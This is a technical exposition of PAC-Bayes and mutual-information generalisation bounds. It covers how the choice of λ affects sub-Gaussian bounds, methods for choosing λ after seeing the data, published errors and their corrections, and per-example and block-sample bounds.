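The square-root bound can be tightened for the 0–1 loss, because it replaces the exact exponential moment with a quadratic. Catoni keeps the exact two-point formula and optimises λ numerically. For n = 1,000, an average empirical risk of 0.2 and an average divergence K = 10, this bounds the risk averaged over samples by just under 0.2604, compared with 0.2707 from the square-root formula with σ = 1/2.

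### The cost of a wrong λ

Suppose the user takes c times the best λ. K/λ is then divided by c and λσ²/(2n) is multiplied by c. Both were σ√(K/(2n)) at the optimum, so the new sum is

(c + 1/c)/2 × σ√(2K/n).

Using c times the best λ multiplies the bound on the generalisation gap by (c + 1/c)/2. This factor is 1.005 if λ is 10% too large, 1.25 if λ is wrong by a factor of two and 5.05 if it is wrong by a factor of ten. The factor is the same for c and 1/c, so halving the best λ loosens the bound as much as doubling it.

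A rough guess at K is therefore enough to choose a good λ. Since λ* is proportional to √K, a guess that is wrong by a factor of four changes λ by a factor of two and increases the gap by a quarter. In the worked example, λ = n is 4.9 times the best value and multiplies the gap by 2.5, while λ = √n is a twentieth of the best value and multiplies the gap by 10.3.

### The choices λ = n and λ = √n

Germain and colleagues use λ = n for their sub-Gaussian bound, which reads

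E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + K/n + σ²/2.

Their reason for using λ = n is that it gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior under the negative log-likelihood loss. They also show that, for this loss, minimising the bound amounts to maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the average likelihood of the sample under the prior. Bayesians use the marginal likelihood to compare models.

The drawback of setting λ = n is that the term λσ²/(2n) becomes σ²/2, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. For the 0–1 loss, it is 0.125. The term also depends on the units. If we recorded the same errors as 0 or 100 percentage points, σ would be 50 and the term would be 1,250 points instead of 12.5. The log loss doesn't have this problem with units, because the logarithm of a probability has its own scale.

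The leftover σ²/2 comes from the λ used in the proof, so it does not mean that the Bayesian posterior overfits by this amount. The general theorem lets us bound the risk of the same posterior with a different λ. In *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017) set out to remove the additive term so that they could study a noisy form of gradient descent. Their version has a gap of order σ√((KL + ln(1/δ) + ln ln M)/n) when the divergence is at least 1, where M is an upper limit on the divergence of the posteriors considered.

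With λ = √n, the limit on the gap is

K/√n + σ²/(2√n),

which goes to zero as n grows if K stays fixed. The disadvantage is that K is now divided by √n instead of n, as *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) notes. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, describe the same trade-off for meta-learning, where an algorithm learns a prior from several related tasks. They call the √n choice consistent, because the gap between the bound and the true error vanishes, but add that λ = n can be better for small samples because the KL terms shrink faster.

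The choices λ = √n and λ = n give equal bounds when the best λ is their geometric mean, n^(3/4), because missing the best λ by a given factor loosens the bound equally in either direction. This happens at K = σ²√n/2, and λ = n gives the smaller bound for any larger K. If K stays at 53.0 and σ = 1/2, λ = n is better until n reaches about 180,000. At that point both choices limit the gap to about 0.125, roughly ten times the 0.012 that the best λ would give.

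For the 0–1 loss at δ = 0.05, λ = √n is too small even when the posterior equals the prior. The confidence term alone contributes 3.0 to K, so the best λ is at least 4.9√n, and it increases with the divergence.

Germain and colleagues' experiment on synthetic regression data shows the effect: the bound with λ = √n converges but gives good guarantees only from about 100,000 training examples. (Their discussion misprints the two choices of λ as 1/√n and 1/n.) Their model has 20 inputs and Gaussian distributions throughout, so we can work out the divergence from their settings. At n = 100,000 it is about 65, which makes K about 68 and K/√n about 0.21. Even with their loose constant, the exponential moment term is only 0.014, so nearly all of the excess comes from dividing K by too small a λ. The cropped loss has a range of 3, so σ = 1.5. For the same posterior, the best λ would be about 2,450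 instead of 316, and the gap would be at most 0.055.

### When K grows with the sample

So far we have held K fixed as n grows, but K often grows too, because a larger sample often moves the posterior further from the prior. In an example by Alquier with d parameters and a Gaussian prior, the posterior narrows as n grows, and K includes a term (d/2) ln n. The best λ then grows like √(n ln n), slightly faster than √n, and the square-root term still goes to zero at the rate √(d ln n/n).

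If K = κn for a constant κ, the best λ is n√(2κ)/σ, which is also proportional to n. The bound on the gap is then σ√(2κ) at every sample size. The choice λ = n is best when K = nσ²/2, and the gap is then at most σ². For the 0–1 loss with n = 10,000, λ = n is best when K = 1,250.

Sometimes the bound should stay constant as n grows. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses independent of the inputs, so every classifier has risk 0.5. Let the prior draw a classifier by labelling each possible input with an independent fair coin toss, and let the posterior be the prior restricted to classifiers that reproduce all n training labels. If the training inputs are distinct, only a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the prior meets this condition, so the divergence is n ln 2. The training error is zero and the true gap is 0.5 for every n, so a bound that went to zero would be false. At n = 10,000, the best λ is about 2.4n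 and the bound on the gap is 0.589.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* sets aside the cases where the divergence K exceeds n as uninteresting, because the bound then no longer decreases with the sample size. For the 0–1 loss, the bound on the gap is already 0.71 when K = n.

### λ in the proof and λ in the algorithm

Suppose a user has trained a randomised classifier by a method that does not involve λ, and wants to certify its risk. λ then appears only in the proof, so a bad choice of λ weakens the certificate, as in the table above, but does not change the classifier or its true risk.

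In the Gibbs posterior, λ is also a setting of the learning algorithm, so changing it changes the predictions. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) describes λ as balancing fitting the data against generalising from them. Alquier concludes that a poor choice of λ harms the performance of the Gibbs posterior as well as its bound. He adds that if the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it will probably not perform well in practice.

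*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information* (2021) proves an upper bound on the Gibbs algorithm's generalisation error for sub-Gaussian losses, and this bound tightens as the inverse temperature falls. Its longer version, *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022), gives the rate as λ/n in our notation. These results can seem to contradict the bound we have just minimised, because a rate of λ/n favours the smallest possible λ, whereas the K/λ term in our bound grows as λ shrinks.

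The term K/λ applies to a fixed posterior, but the Gibbs posterior moves towards the prior as λ falls. For small λ, its KL divergence from the prior is approximately λ²/2 times the variance of r(θ) under the prior, so KL/λ also goes to zero. The only part that still grows is ln(1/δ)/λ, which is needed for the bound to hold with high probability. The bounds in the two Gibbs papers are on the gap averaged over samples, so they do not include this term. The risk can still be high when the gap is small. At λ = 0, the Gibbs posterior is the prior, which has no generalisation gap on average because it does not depend on the sample.

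The λ used to train the Gibbs posterior can also differ from the λ used in the bound. This matters for Bayesian posteriors, which fix the training λ at n, and for "cold" posteriors, which set it above n. For cold posteriors, *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) finds a bound that keeps falling as λ rises past n.

### Assuming the wrong variance proxy

The best λ and the resulting gap both depend on σ, the smallest valid sub-Gaussian parameter. The user has to assume a value s for this parameter, which may differ from σ.

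If s is larger than σ, the bound remains valid because s² is still a valid proxy, but the stated gap, s√(2K/n), is too large by a factor of s/σ. The user can remove part of this excess by later establishing the smaller proxy σ² with an argument that does not use the sample. For example, if λ was chosen for s = 2σ, keeping that λ and replacing s² with σ² in the term λs²/(2n) reduces the factor from 2 to 1.25, the usual factor when λ is half its optimal value.

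If s is smaller than σ, the stated gap is too small and the proof no longer supports it. We can measure the damage by finding the failure probability δ′ at which the stated bound would still follow from the theorem. With λ = √(2nK)/s, the true proxy adds λ²(σ² − s²)/(2n) = K(σ²/s² − 1) to the limit on Ψ, and the confidence term has to absorb it:

ln(1/δ′) = ln(1/δ) − K(σ²/s² − 1).

If the user assumes s = 0.49 instead of 0.50 in the worked example, the stated gap falls only from 0.0515 to 0.0504, but δ′ rises from 0.05 to 0.44. At s = 0.485, δ′ exceeds 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees the stated gap, though the bound may still hold on most samples. This sensitivity comes from the factor K, so it is worse for posteriors far from the prior. A user who knows the right σ can restore the full 95% guarantee at s = 0.49 by adding only 0.001 to the stated gap.

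In practice, the user often doesn't know σ. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) has the same problem with rewards in sequential decisions, and its experiments use two heuristics. One is the upper bound from Hoeffding's lemma, which can be very loose. The other is the empirical variance, which generally underestimates the variance proxy σ² because even the true variance is only a lower bound on it. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the first heuristic loosens the bound, and the second can invalidate the guarantee.

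## Can λ be chosen after seeing the data?

In the worked example, with n = 10,000, σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the best λ was 2,059, which gave a bound of 0.0515 on the gap. We calculated that λ from KL(ρ‖π) = 50. But the posterior depends on the sample, so a user learns the divergence only after training, while the theorem requires λ to be fixed before the data arrive. The theorem therefore guarantees the 0.0515 bound only if the user happened to choose λ = 2,059 beforehand. Several methods come close to this bound, but each increases the complexity term K.

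Choosing λ after seeing the data is not a problem if the posterior always puts all its weight on one predictor from a countable class. The divergence is then ln(1/π(θ)), which the user knows in advance for every θ, so each predictor can have its own λ and its own share δπ(θ) of the failure probability. The shares add up to δ, so the bound σ√(2K/n) holds with no extra term. For other posteriors, the divergence can take many values, and the sample determines which.

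### Why λ has to come first

Write G for the average gap E_ρ R − E_ρ r. For a fixed λ, the sub-Gaussian bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ρ at once,

λG ≤ K + λ²σ²/(2n).

For each fixed λ, this inequality fails on a set of samples whose probability is at most δ. This set depends on λ. If the user picks λ after seeing the sample, the inequality is guaranteed to hold only when the sample lies outside all of these sets, and their union can have probability far above δ.

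An artificial example shows that the bound with the best λ can be false, not just unproved. Let n = 1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, and let the prior be uniform over predictors arranged on a circle. Ten kinds of unusual training example, numbered k = 1 to 10, each occur with probability 0.049. An example of kind k makes the loss fall 4k below its mean for every predictor on a randomly placed arc covering a fraction 20.2·exp(−8k²) of the circle. All other losses are a tiny amount above their mean. Any given predictor's loss therefore falls 4k below its mean with probability 0.99·exp(−8k²), which is just rare enough for a variance proxy of 1.

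After an example of kind k, the user spreads the posterior evenly over the arc. Then G = 4k and K = 8k² − 0.01, so √(2K) is slightly less than 4k and the bound σ√(2K/n) fails. It fails for all ten kinds, which have a total probability of 0.49, although its nominal failure probability is 0.05. If λ is fixed in advance, the inequality fails for at most one of the ten kinds.

### An error in print

Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, proved that for each λ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

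λ²σ²/(2n) − λG + K ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is a parabola in λ. If it is non-negative at every λ on the same sample, its discriminant cannot be positive, so G² ≤ 2σ²K/n, which is the square-root bound with nothing added for choosing λ after seeing the data. The paper uses this argument, but it shows only that the parabola is probably non-negative at any one λ. The argument is valid for the paper's bound on the gap averaged over samples, because that inequality holds for all λ with certainty.

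They presented the result as a new proof of a bound from Guedj and Pujol's *Still No Free Lunches* (2021), first released as a preprint in 2019. Banerjee and Montúfar pointed out the mistake in a remark in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*. They name two papers by Hellström and Durisi and object that these optimise λ "for free", when choosing λ from the data requires an extra term in the bound. In *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund attribute the same mistake to Guedj and Pujol.

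In their 2021 *Corrections to "Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density"*, Hellström and Durisi acknowledged that their inequality holds only for a fixed λ and replaced the four affected bounds. Other bounds in the original paper still hold unchanged because they contain a moment of the divergence, averaged over samples, instead of the divergence itself. This moment doesn't depend on the sample, so the proof can use it to set λ in advance.

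Maurer met the same obstacle in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, which bounds the risk of a single predictor drawn from the Gibbs posterior. In that bound, a data-dependent quantity Λ replaces the KL divergence. Λ is small when the prior gives a lot of weight to predictors whose empirical risk is similar to or lower than that of the predictor drawn. Maurer describes the temptation to divide by λ and optimise, and continues: "Unfortunately the last step is impossible, since the optimal λ is data-dependent". The paper instead divides the possible values of Λ into layers and treats each layer separately. For Λ ≥ 1, this limits the gap to

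2σ√((Λ + ½ ln(2Λ/δ))/n).

For large Λ, this is about √2 times what the invalid optimisation would have given. Maurer also suggests that λ = √n always seems a good choice for fixing λ beforehand, but in the running example that choice bounded the gap only by 0.531.

### Trying a grid of values

The standard remedy is to choose a finite list of candidate values for λ before seeing the data. If the list has m values, the user applies the theorem to each with failure probability δ/m. By the union bound, all m inequalities hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user may look at the data and report the smallest bound. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ), which adds ln m to K.

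The arithmetic grid 1, 2, …, n contains a value almost equal to the best λ, but using this grid adds ln n = 9.2 to K. The bound in the running example becomes 0.0558.

A geometric grid is much shorter. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* describes one made up of the powers of e between 1 and n, which Langford and Caruana used, as did Catoni. For n = 10,000 it has ten values, so K grows by only 2.3. The best λ is now 2,103, and the better of the two neighbouring candidates is e⁸ ≈ 2,981. Rounding to it loosens the bound by 6%, giving 0.0558 again. In the worst case, the best λ lies midway between two candidates on the logarithmic scale, and rounding loosens the bound by 13%.

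We can do better by using what we know before seeing the data. Because of the confidence term, the best λ is at least 4.9√n, or 490. If the best λ is above 40,000, the bound on the gap exceeds 1, which is trivial for a 0–1 loss. Twenty values that start at 500 and increase by 25% each time cover almost all of this range. Using them adds ln 20 = 3.0 to K, and rounding λ to one of them increases the bound by at most about 0.6% within the range they cover. For the running example, the bound is 0.0532.

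Banerjee and Montúfar give a general formula of this kind. For a constant α > 1, fixed in advance, and every λ up to n, their result limits the gap in the running example to

(α/λ)·[KL(ρ‖π) + ln((log_α √n + e)/δ)] + λσ²/(2n).

Here α is the ratio between neighbouring grid values, and the factor α in front accounts for rounding λ to the grid. At the best λ, the bound is 0.0546 for α = 1.02 but 0.0864 for α = e. The second figure is much worse than the 0.0558 we found for powers of e, because the formula includes the rise in K/λ from rounding but not the compensating fall in λσ²/(2n).

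*More PAC-Bayes bounds* objects that a grid has to suit the particular problem and may not contain the best λ. *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff Bounds for Unbounded Losses* (Casado, Ortega and colleagues, 2024) also makes the second objection. These objections matter less for a sub-Gaussian loss, because the best λ has a formula and the bound is so flat around its minimum that using a modest grid loosens it very little. If the loss is unbounded and λ has no natural upper limit, the grid can be infinite, as long as the failure probabilities assigned to its values add up to δ.

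### Removing λ with a squared exponential moment

Hellström and Durisi's correction avoids λ altogether. It relies on a property of sub-Gaussian variables that they take from Wainwright's *High-Dimensional Statistics*. If X has mean zero and variance proxy σ², then for every t in [0,1),

E exp(tX²/(2σ²)) ≤ (1 − t)^(−1/2).

To prove this, let s be a normal random variable, independent of X, with mean zero and variance t/σ². For any fixed x, averaging exp(sx) over s gives exp(tx²/(2σ²)). The left-hand side of the property is therefore the average of exp(sX) over both s and X. If we average over X first, the result is at most exp(σ²s²/2) by the sub-Gaussian assumption. The average of this bound over s is (1 − t)^(−1/2).

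The variable s takes the place of λ. The proof averages over all values of λ instead of selecting one, which is possible because the sub-Gaussian inequality holds for every real s. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* calls this general approach the method of mixtures and notes that it often introduces a new parameter, such as the variance of a normal distribution. Here, the new parameter is t.

For a fixed predictor, the gap R(θ) − r(θ) has mean zero and variance proxy σ²/n. Setting t = 1 − 1/n gives

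E_S exp((n − 1)(R(θ) − r(θ))²/(2σ²)) ≤ √n.

The rest follows the proof of the general bound, with h(θ) = (n − 1)(R(θ) − r(θ))²/(2σ²) in place of λ(R(θ) − r(θ)). The Donsker–Varadhan formula changes the average from the prior to the posterior, and Markov's inequality replaces the unknown exponential moment with √n/δ. By Jensen's inequality, the square of the average gap is at most the average of the squared gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once,

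|E_ρ R − E_ρ r| ≤ σ√(2(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(√n/δ))/(n − 1)).

In the running example, ln(√n/δ) is 7.6, compared with 3.0 for ln(1/δ). The bound is 0.0537 and limits the gap in both directions. A bound of nearly the same form was already known for losses between 0 and 1. This is McAllester's bound, with a constant due to Maurer in 2004, and it gives 0.0538.

The √n inside the logarithm comes from the choice t = 1 − 1/n. For any other t fixed in advance, the same proof gives

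|E_ρ R − E_ρ r| ≤ σ√(2(K + ½ ln(1/(1 − t)))/(tn)).

At t = 0.99, the addition to K is 2.3 for every sample size, and dividing by t increases the bound by another 0.5%, which gives 0.0528 for the running example. The penalty for choosing λ after seeing the data therefore need not grow with n. The reason to let t approach 1 is to remove the factor 1/t, which matters only when K is large.

### Dividing the samples by the size of the divergence

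*More PAC-Bayes bounds* obtains a λ-free bound by using a grid over values of the KL divergence instead of values of λ. The proof rounds the divergence up to a whole number k between 1 and n. For samples where the rounded divergence is k, it replaces KL(ρ‖π) with k, so the best λ depends on k but not on the data. It then applies the fixed-λ bound for each k with failure probability δ/n and adds up the failure probabilities.

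Rounding increases the divergence by less than 1, and dividing δ by n adds ln n. The bound on the gap, when KL(ρ‖π) ≤ n, is

σ√(2(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(en/δ))/n).

In the running example this is 0.0562. The method's advantage is that it works, with the same division into cases, for any loss whose cumulant generating function has a known convex upper bound, even when the best λ has no explicit formula.

Ruling out large divergences before seeing the data lowers the bound. If the bound needs to cover only posteriors with a divergence of up to 100, for example, 100 cases suffice, en becomes 100e, and the bound is 0.0541. In another version in the same paper, the cases grow by a factor of e, which replaces ln(en) with ln(2 + ln n) but multiplies the divergence by e. That version gives 0.0841 here. For n = 10,000, it improves on the ln(en) version only when the divergence is below about 4.5.

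The failure probability can also be shared unequally. If case k receives a share proportional to 1/k², the shares have a finite sum even with infinitely many cases, and the bound no longer needs a limit on the divergence. The term ln(en/δ) becomes

ln(eπ²(KL(ρ‖π) + 1)²/(6δ)),

where π² is the square of the number 3.14…, not the prior. The price now depends on the divergence and not on n. The result for the running example is 0.0558.

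### A bound for every λ at once

Casado and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all λ simultaneously without dividing anything into cases. For a fixed predictor, let C(a) be the convex conjugate of the cumulant generating function of R(θ) − ℓ(θ,z). Chernoff's method, the same argument that gave the sub-Gaussian tail bound, shows that the gap exceeds a with probability at most exp(−nC(a)). This means that n times C, evaluated at the gap, has a tail no heavier than that of an exponential random variable with mean 1. They conclude that

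E_S exp((n − 1)·C(R(θ) − r(θ))) ≤ n.

The factor n − 1 is necessary because the exponential of an exponential variable with mean 1 has an infinite expectation. From here the proof again uses the change of measure, Markov's inequality and convexity. For a sub-Gaussian loss, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ and all λ > 0,

E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/λ + λσ²/(2(n − 1)).

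(Casado and colleagues parametrise λ slightly differently.) The user may now choose the best λ for the data, which gives a gap of at most

σ√(2(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1)).

In the running example this is 0.0558. Casado and colleagues note that a grid with n values incurs the same ln n penalty.

When C(a) = a²/(2σ²), Casado and colleagues' proof and Hellström and Durisi's correction bound the same exponential moment, the first by n and the second by √n. The first bound is looser because the proof uses only the tail inequality, which overstates even the tail of a normal distribution, while the correction uses the sub-Gaussian inequality directly. But the tail argument also covers losses that aren't sub-Gaussian and allows assumptions that differ between predictors. It needs a bound on the exponential moment only for positive λ, whereas the correction needs one for every real λ.

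### What the freedom costs

The table lists the bounds on the gap for the running example and adds the case where the posterior equals the prior, so the divergence is zero.

| Method | KL = 50 | KL = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best λ, if known in advance | 0.0515 | 0.0122 |
| Arithmetic grid, n values | 0.0558 | 0.0247 |
| Powers of e, 10 values | 0.0558 | 0.0182 |
| Steps of 25%, 20 values | 0.0532 | 0.0174 |
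| Squared exponential moment, t = 1 − 1/n | 0.0537 | 0.0195 |
| Squared exponential moment, t = 0.99 | 0.0528 | 0.0164 |
| *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, equal shares | 0.0562 | 0.0257 |
| *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, shares proportional to 1/k² | 0.0558 | 0.0150 |
| Casado and colleagues | 0.0558 | 0.0247 |

For the posterior with a divergence of 50, choosing λ after seeing the data loosens the bound by between 3% and 9%. The percentage is higher when the posterior stays close to the prior, because the addition to K is then large compared with K. At a divergence of zero, the bound loosens by between 22% and 110%. For a divergence in the thousands, which is common for neural networks, even an extra ln n hardly changes the bound.

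Setting λ in advance from a good guess at K can give a tighter bound than any of these methods. Hellström and Durisi's corrected bound is 4% above the unattainable 0.0515, and a λ set this way does better if the guess is within a factor of about 1.8 of K. But a bad guess can make the bound arbitrarily loose, whereas the other methods work for whatever posterior the training produces.

With the 0–1 loss, using the quadratic loosens the bound more than choosing λ after seeing the data does. For losses between 0 and 1, *More PAC-Bayes bounds* proves a version of Catoni's bound that holds for every λ at once. It keeps the exact two-point formula and adds at most ln(2 + √(2n)) to K. If the average training error is 0.10 in the running example, this version limits the risk to 0.135, while the quadratic gives 0.151 even with the best λ.

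## How does the same quadratic give bounds in terms of mutual information?

The best λ depends on the KL divergence, which varies with the sample, so a user cannot simply optimise λ after training. Averaging the bound over all possible samples removes this problem, because the average divergence is a fixed number. With the right prior, this average is the mutual information between the training sample and the learned predictor. The proof uses the same change of measure and the same quadratic, but the result bounds only the average generalisation gap.

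### Mutual information as an expected divergence

Let W be the predictor that a learning algorithm draws from its posterior ρ_S after seeing the sample S. Averaging the posteriors over all samples gives a distribution P_W, which describes W for someone who has not seen the sample. The mutual information is

I(S;W) = E_S KL(ρ_S‖P_W).

The mutual information is zero if the algorithm ignores the data, and it grows as the posterior for a particular sample moves away from the average posterior. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

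P_W does not depend on the sample, so it is a legitimate prior, although only someone who knew the data distribution could compute it. For any other fixed prior π,

E_S KL(ρ_S‖π) = I(S;W) + KL(P_W‖π).

I(S;W) is therefore the smallest expected divergence that any fixed prior can achieve. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues, 2019) describes this result as folklore.

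Suppose an algorithm selects exactly one of our four classifiers for each sample. The divergence from the uniform prior is then ln 4 = 1.39 for every sample. If the algorithm selects A on 90% of samples and B on the other 10%, the mutual information is the entropy of that choice, which is only 0.33.

### The bound and the choice of λ

Write Δ = E[R(W) − r(W)] for the expected gap, where the expectation covers both the sample and the draw of W. With P_W as the prior, the change of measure gives, for every sample,

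λ(E_ρ R − E_ρ r) ≤ KL(ρ_S‖P_W) + ln Z(S).

The PAC-Bayes proof now applies Markov's inequality to Z(S). Here we take the expectation over samples instead. The divergence becomes I(S;W), and by Jensen's inequality the expectation of ln Z(S) is at most ln E_S Z(S), which is Ψ(λ,n). If the loss of every predictor is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ², then Ψ(λ,n) ≤ λ²σ²/(2n) as before, so

λΔ ≤ I(S;W) + λ²σ²/(2n).

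There is no ln(1/δ), because we never used Markov's inequality. I(S;W) depends on the algorithm and the data distribution but not on the sample that the user happens to draw. We can therefore set λ = √(2n·I(S;W))/σ without a grid or any other correction. The user doesn't need to know this λ, which appears only in the proof. The result is

Δ ≤ σ√(2·I(S;W)/n).

With n = 10,000, σ = 1/2 and I(S;W) = 50 nats, the best λ is 2,000 and the expected gap is at most 0.05. For losses between 0 and 1 the bound simplifies to √(I(S;W)/(2n)), as *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) notes in its review of earlier results.

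So far λ has been positive. To show that Δ cannot be far below zero either, we repeat the argument with negative λ, where dividing by λ reverses the inequality. Together the two signs give

|Δ| ≤ σ√(2·I(S;W)/n).

This needs the sub-Gaussian inequality for every real t, whereas an upper bound on the risk needs it only for negative t. A negative gap occurs, for example, if an algorithm picks the classifier with the most training mistakes, since some of those mistakes are probably due to chance.

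Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved the two-sided bound in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. They handle both signs at once with the parabola argument that Hellström and Durisi later used. This argument is valid for a bound on the average gap.

The idea came from Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, who were studying data analysis in general. In their model, an analyst could compute any of m estimates φ₁, …, φ_m from the data and reports one of them, φ_T, after looking at the data. If each estimate is sub-Gaussian around its own mean μᵢ with proxy σ², then

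|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2·I(T;φ)).

If the estimates are m independent normal variables with mean zero and the analyst reports the largest, the information is ln m and the bound is σ√(2 ln m). For m = 1,000 the bound is 3.72σ, while the true average of the largest estimate is about 3.24σ, and the ratio tends to 1 as m grows. The bound is useless if the analyst uses φ₁ only as a random number to decide which of the other, independent estimates to report, because the information is then about ln m but there is no bias.

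Xu and Raginsky extended the result to infinite classes of predictors and replaced the estimates with the whole training sample. This cannot decrease the information, because the empirical risks are functions of the sample. For example, suppose an algorithm stores the order of its 100 training examples in a parameter that does not affect predictions. The order does not affect the empirical risks, so Russo and Zou's quantity stays the same. But if the examples are all distinct, I(S;W) rises to at least ln(100!) ≈ 364 nats, and the bound for a 0–1 loss becomes 1.35 or more. Xu and Raginsky use I(S;W) despite this because it is often much easier to evaluate.

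### What has to be sub-Gaussian?

Xu and Raginsky derive their theorem from a general lemma. Let S̄ and W̄ have the same distributions as S and W but be independent of each other. If f(S̄,W̄) is sub-Gaussian with proxy τ², then E f(S,W) differs from E f(S̄,W̄) by at most τ√(2·I(S;W)). They take f to be the empirical risk, which has proxy σ²/n for each fixed predictor, and conclude that it has the same proxy when the predictor is the random W̄.

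That step is wrong, because different predictors have different risks. Suppose W̄ is equally likely to be a classifier with risk 0.1 or one with risk 0.5, and let n = 10,000. For each classifier, the empirical risk has a variance proxy of 0.000025. But the random choice between classifiers adds a variance of 0.04, which does not shrink as n grows. Since a variance proxy is never smaller than the variance, the true proxy is at least 1,600 times the claimed one. With two classifiers, the mutual information is at most ln 2 nats, and at that value the theorem gives a bound of 0.006. With a proxy of at least 0.04, the lemma would give a bound of at least 0.24 at the same value.

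Negrea and colleagues identified the error and gave an example in which the sub-Gaussian property is lost. Let ℓ(w,z) = w + z, where z is a standard normal variable. This loss is sub-Gaussian with proxy 1 for every fixed w. But if W̄ has a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are too heavy for it to have a mean, the loss under independent draws has no mean either and so is not sub-Gaussian. They trace the mistake to how the variance is split. The total variance is the average variance within each predictor plus the variance between the predictors' means. The faulty step ignores the second part, which is zero only if all predictors have the same risk and there is nothing to learn.

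The theorem is correct, and its proof can be repaired by centring the loss at R(w) separately for each w. Because r(w) − R(w) has mean zero for every predictor, differences in risk between predictors no longer matter. Our derivation above avoids the error because Ψ is already centred in this way. Russo and Zou's proof also avoids it because it compares each estimate with its own mean.

Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, instead assume that the loss ℓ(W̄,z), on a new example z independent of W̄, is sub-Gaussian around its overall mean. This condition neither implies nor follows from the condition for every w. The Cauchy example satisfies the condition for every w but fails theirs. Conversely, their condition allows arbitrarily heavy-tailed losses for predictors that the algorithm never outputs. For a 0–1 loss, both conditions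 hold with a proxy of 1/4.

### One training example at a time

If W is a deterministic function of the sample and has a continuous distribution, I(S;W) is infinite, because each posterior is a point mass at a value that has probability zero under P_W. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026), a study of data augmentation, cites this as the reason for bounds that consider one training example at a time.

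Bu and colleagues proved a bound of this kind. They write the expected gap as an average of n terms,

Δ = (1/n)·Σᵢ E[R(W) − ℓ(W,zᵢ)],

and apply the mutual-information bound to each term with a sample size of one. This gives

|Δ| ≤ (1/n)·Σᵢ σ√(2·I(W;zᵢ)).

Even if W is a function of the whole sample S, one example zᵢ does not determine it, because the other n − 1 examples are still random. I(W;zᵢ) can therefore be finite when I(S;W) is infinite.

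The bound using the individual terms I(W;zᵢ) is never worse than the original, which uses I(S;W). For independent examples, the individual terms add up to at most I(S;W), and because the square root is concave, the average of their square roots is at most the square root of their average. The difference comes from information about W that is present only in combinations of examples. Suppose each example includes a fair coin toss and the algorithm chooses between two predictors according to whether the number of heads is odd or even. With two or more examples, the choice is independent of any single toss, so every I(W;zᵢ) is zero and the bound correctly gives an expected gap of zero, although I(S;W) is ln 2.

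Bu and colleagues test the bound on a mean-estimation problem, where the examples are normal vectors in d dimensions with variance v in each coordinate. The predictor W is the sample mean and the loss is the squared distance ‖w − z‖². Here I(S;W) is infinite. There is also no single proxy that works for every w, because the variance of the loss grows without limit as w moves away from the true mean.

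Under independent draws, W̄ stays close to the true mean, and the loss is v(n + 1)/n times a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. Its upper tail is too heavy for a sub-Gaussian variable. But the sample mean minimises the empirical risk, so the expected gap cannot be negative, and an upper bound needs only negative t. On that side, the sub-Gaussian inequality holds with proxy 2dv²(n + 1)²/n². The information in one example is (d/2)·ln(n/(n − 1)), and the bound is

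Δ ≤ vd·((n + 1)/n)·√(2 ln(n/(n − 1))).

The true gap is 2vd/n. With v = d = 1 and n = 100, the bound is 0.143 and the gap is 0.020. At n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0141 and the gap is 0.0002. The bound is finite, but it falls like 1/√n, more slowly than the gap, which falls like 1/n.

The bound is much tighter in another of their examples. Each data point z is a two-dimensional standard normal vector, the predictor w is a point on the unit circle, and the loss is minus the inner product of w and z. For each w, the loss is normal with variance 1. The algorithm chooses W in the direction of the sample mean, so I(S;W) is again infinite, and the true gap is √(π/(2n)). Expanding their formula for the distribution of W given one data point shows that I(W;zᵢ) is approximately π/(4n) for large n. With σ = 1, the bound is also approximately √(π/(2n)), so it is asymptotically exact.

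### Blocks of examples

Matthias Frey, Jingge Zhu and Michael Gastpar generalise this approach in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, where MAC stands for "mean approximately correct". They divide the sample into n/m blocks S₁, S₂, … of m examples each. For a sub-Gaussian loss and any fixed prior π, their corollary gives

Δ ≤ σ√((2/n)·Σⱼ E KL(P_{W|Sⱼ}‖π)),

where P_{W|Sⱼ} is the distribution of W for someone who has seen only block j. A single block of n examples gives the PAC-Bayes bound averaged over samples, and blocks of one example give a version of the individual-sample bound with a free choice of prior.

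With π = P_W, smaller blocks are never worse, for the same reason as before. Any other prior adds KL(P_W‖π) once per block. If this divergence is 0.01 nats and n = 10,000, blocks of one example add 100 nats to the sum, while blocks of 100 examples add 1 nat. Larger blocks can therefore help when the user knows P_W only roughly.

Their worked example is again a mean, in one dimension with variance 1, but they cap the squared error at 1 so that σ = 1/2. With a normal prior centred on the true mean with variance (n − m)/n², each block has an expected divergence of m/(2(n − m)). The corollary then gives

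Δ ≤ 1/(2√(n − m)).

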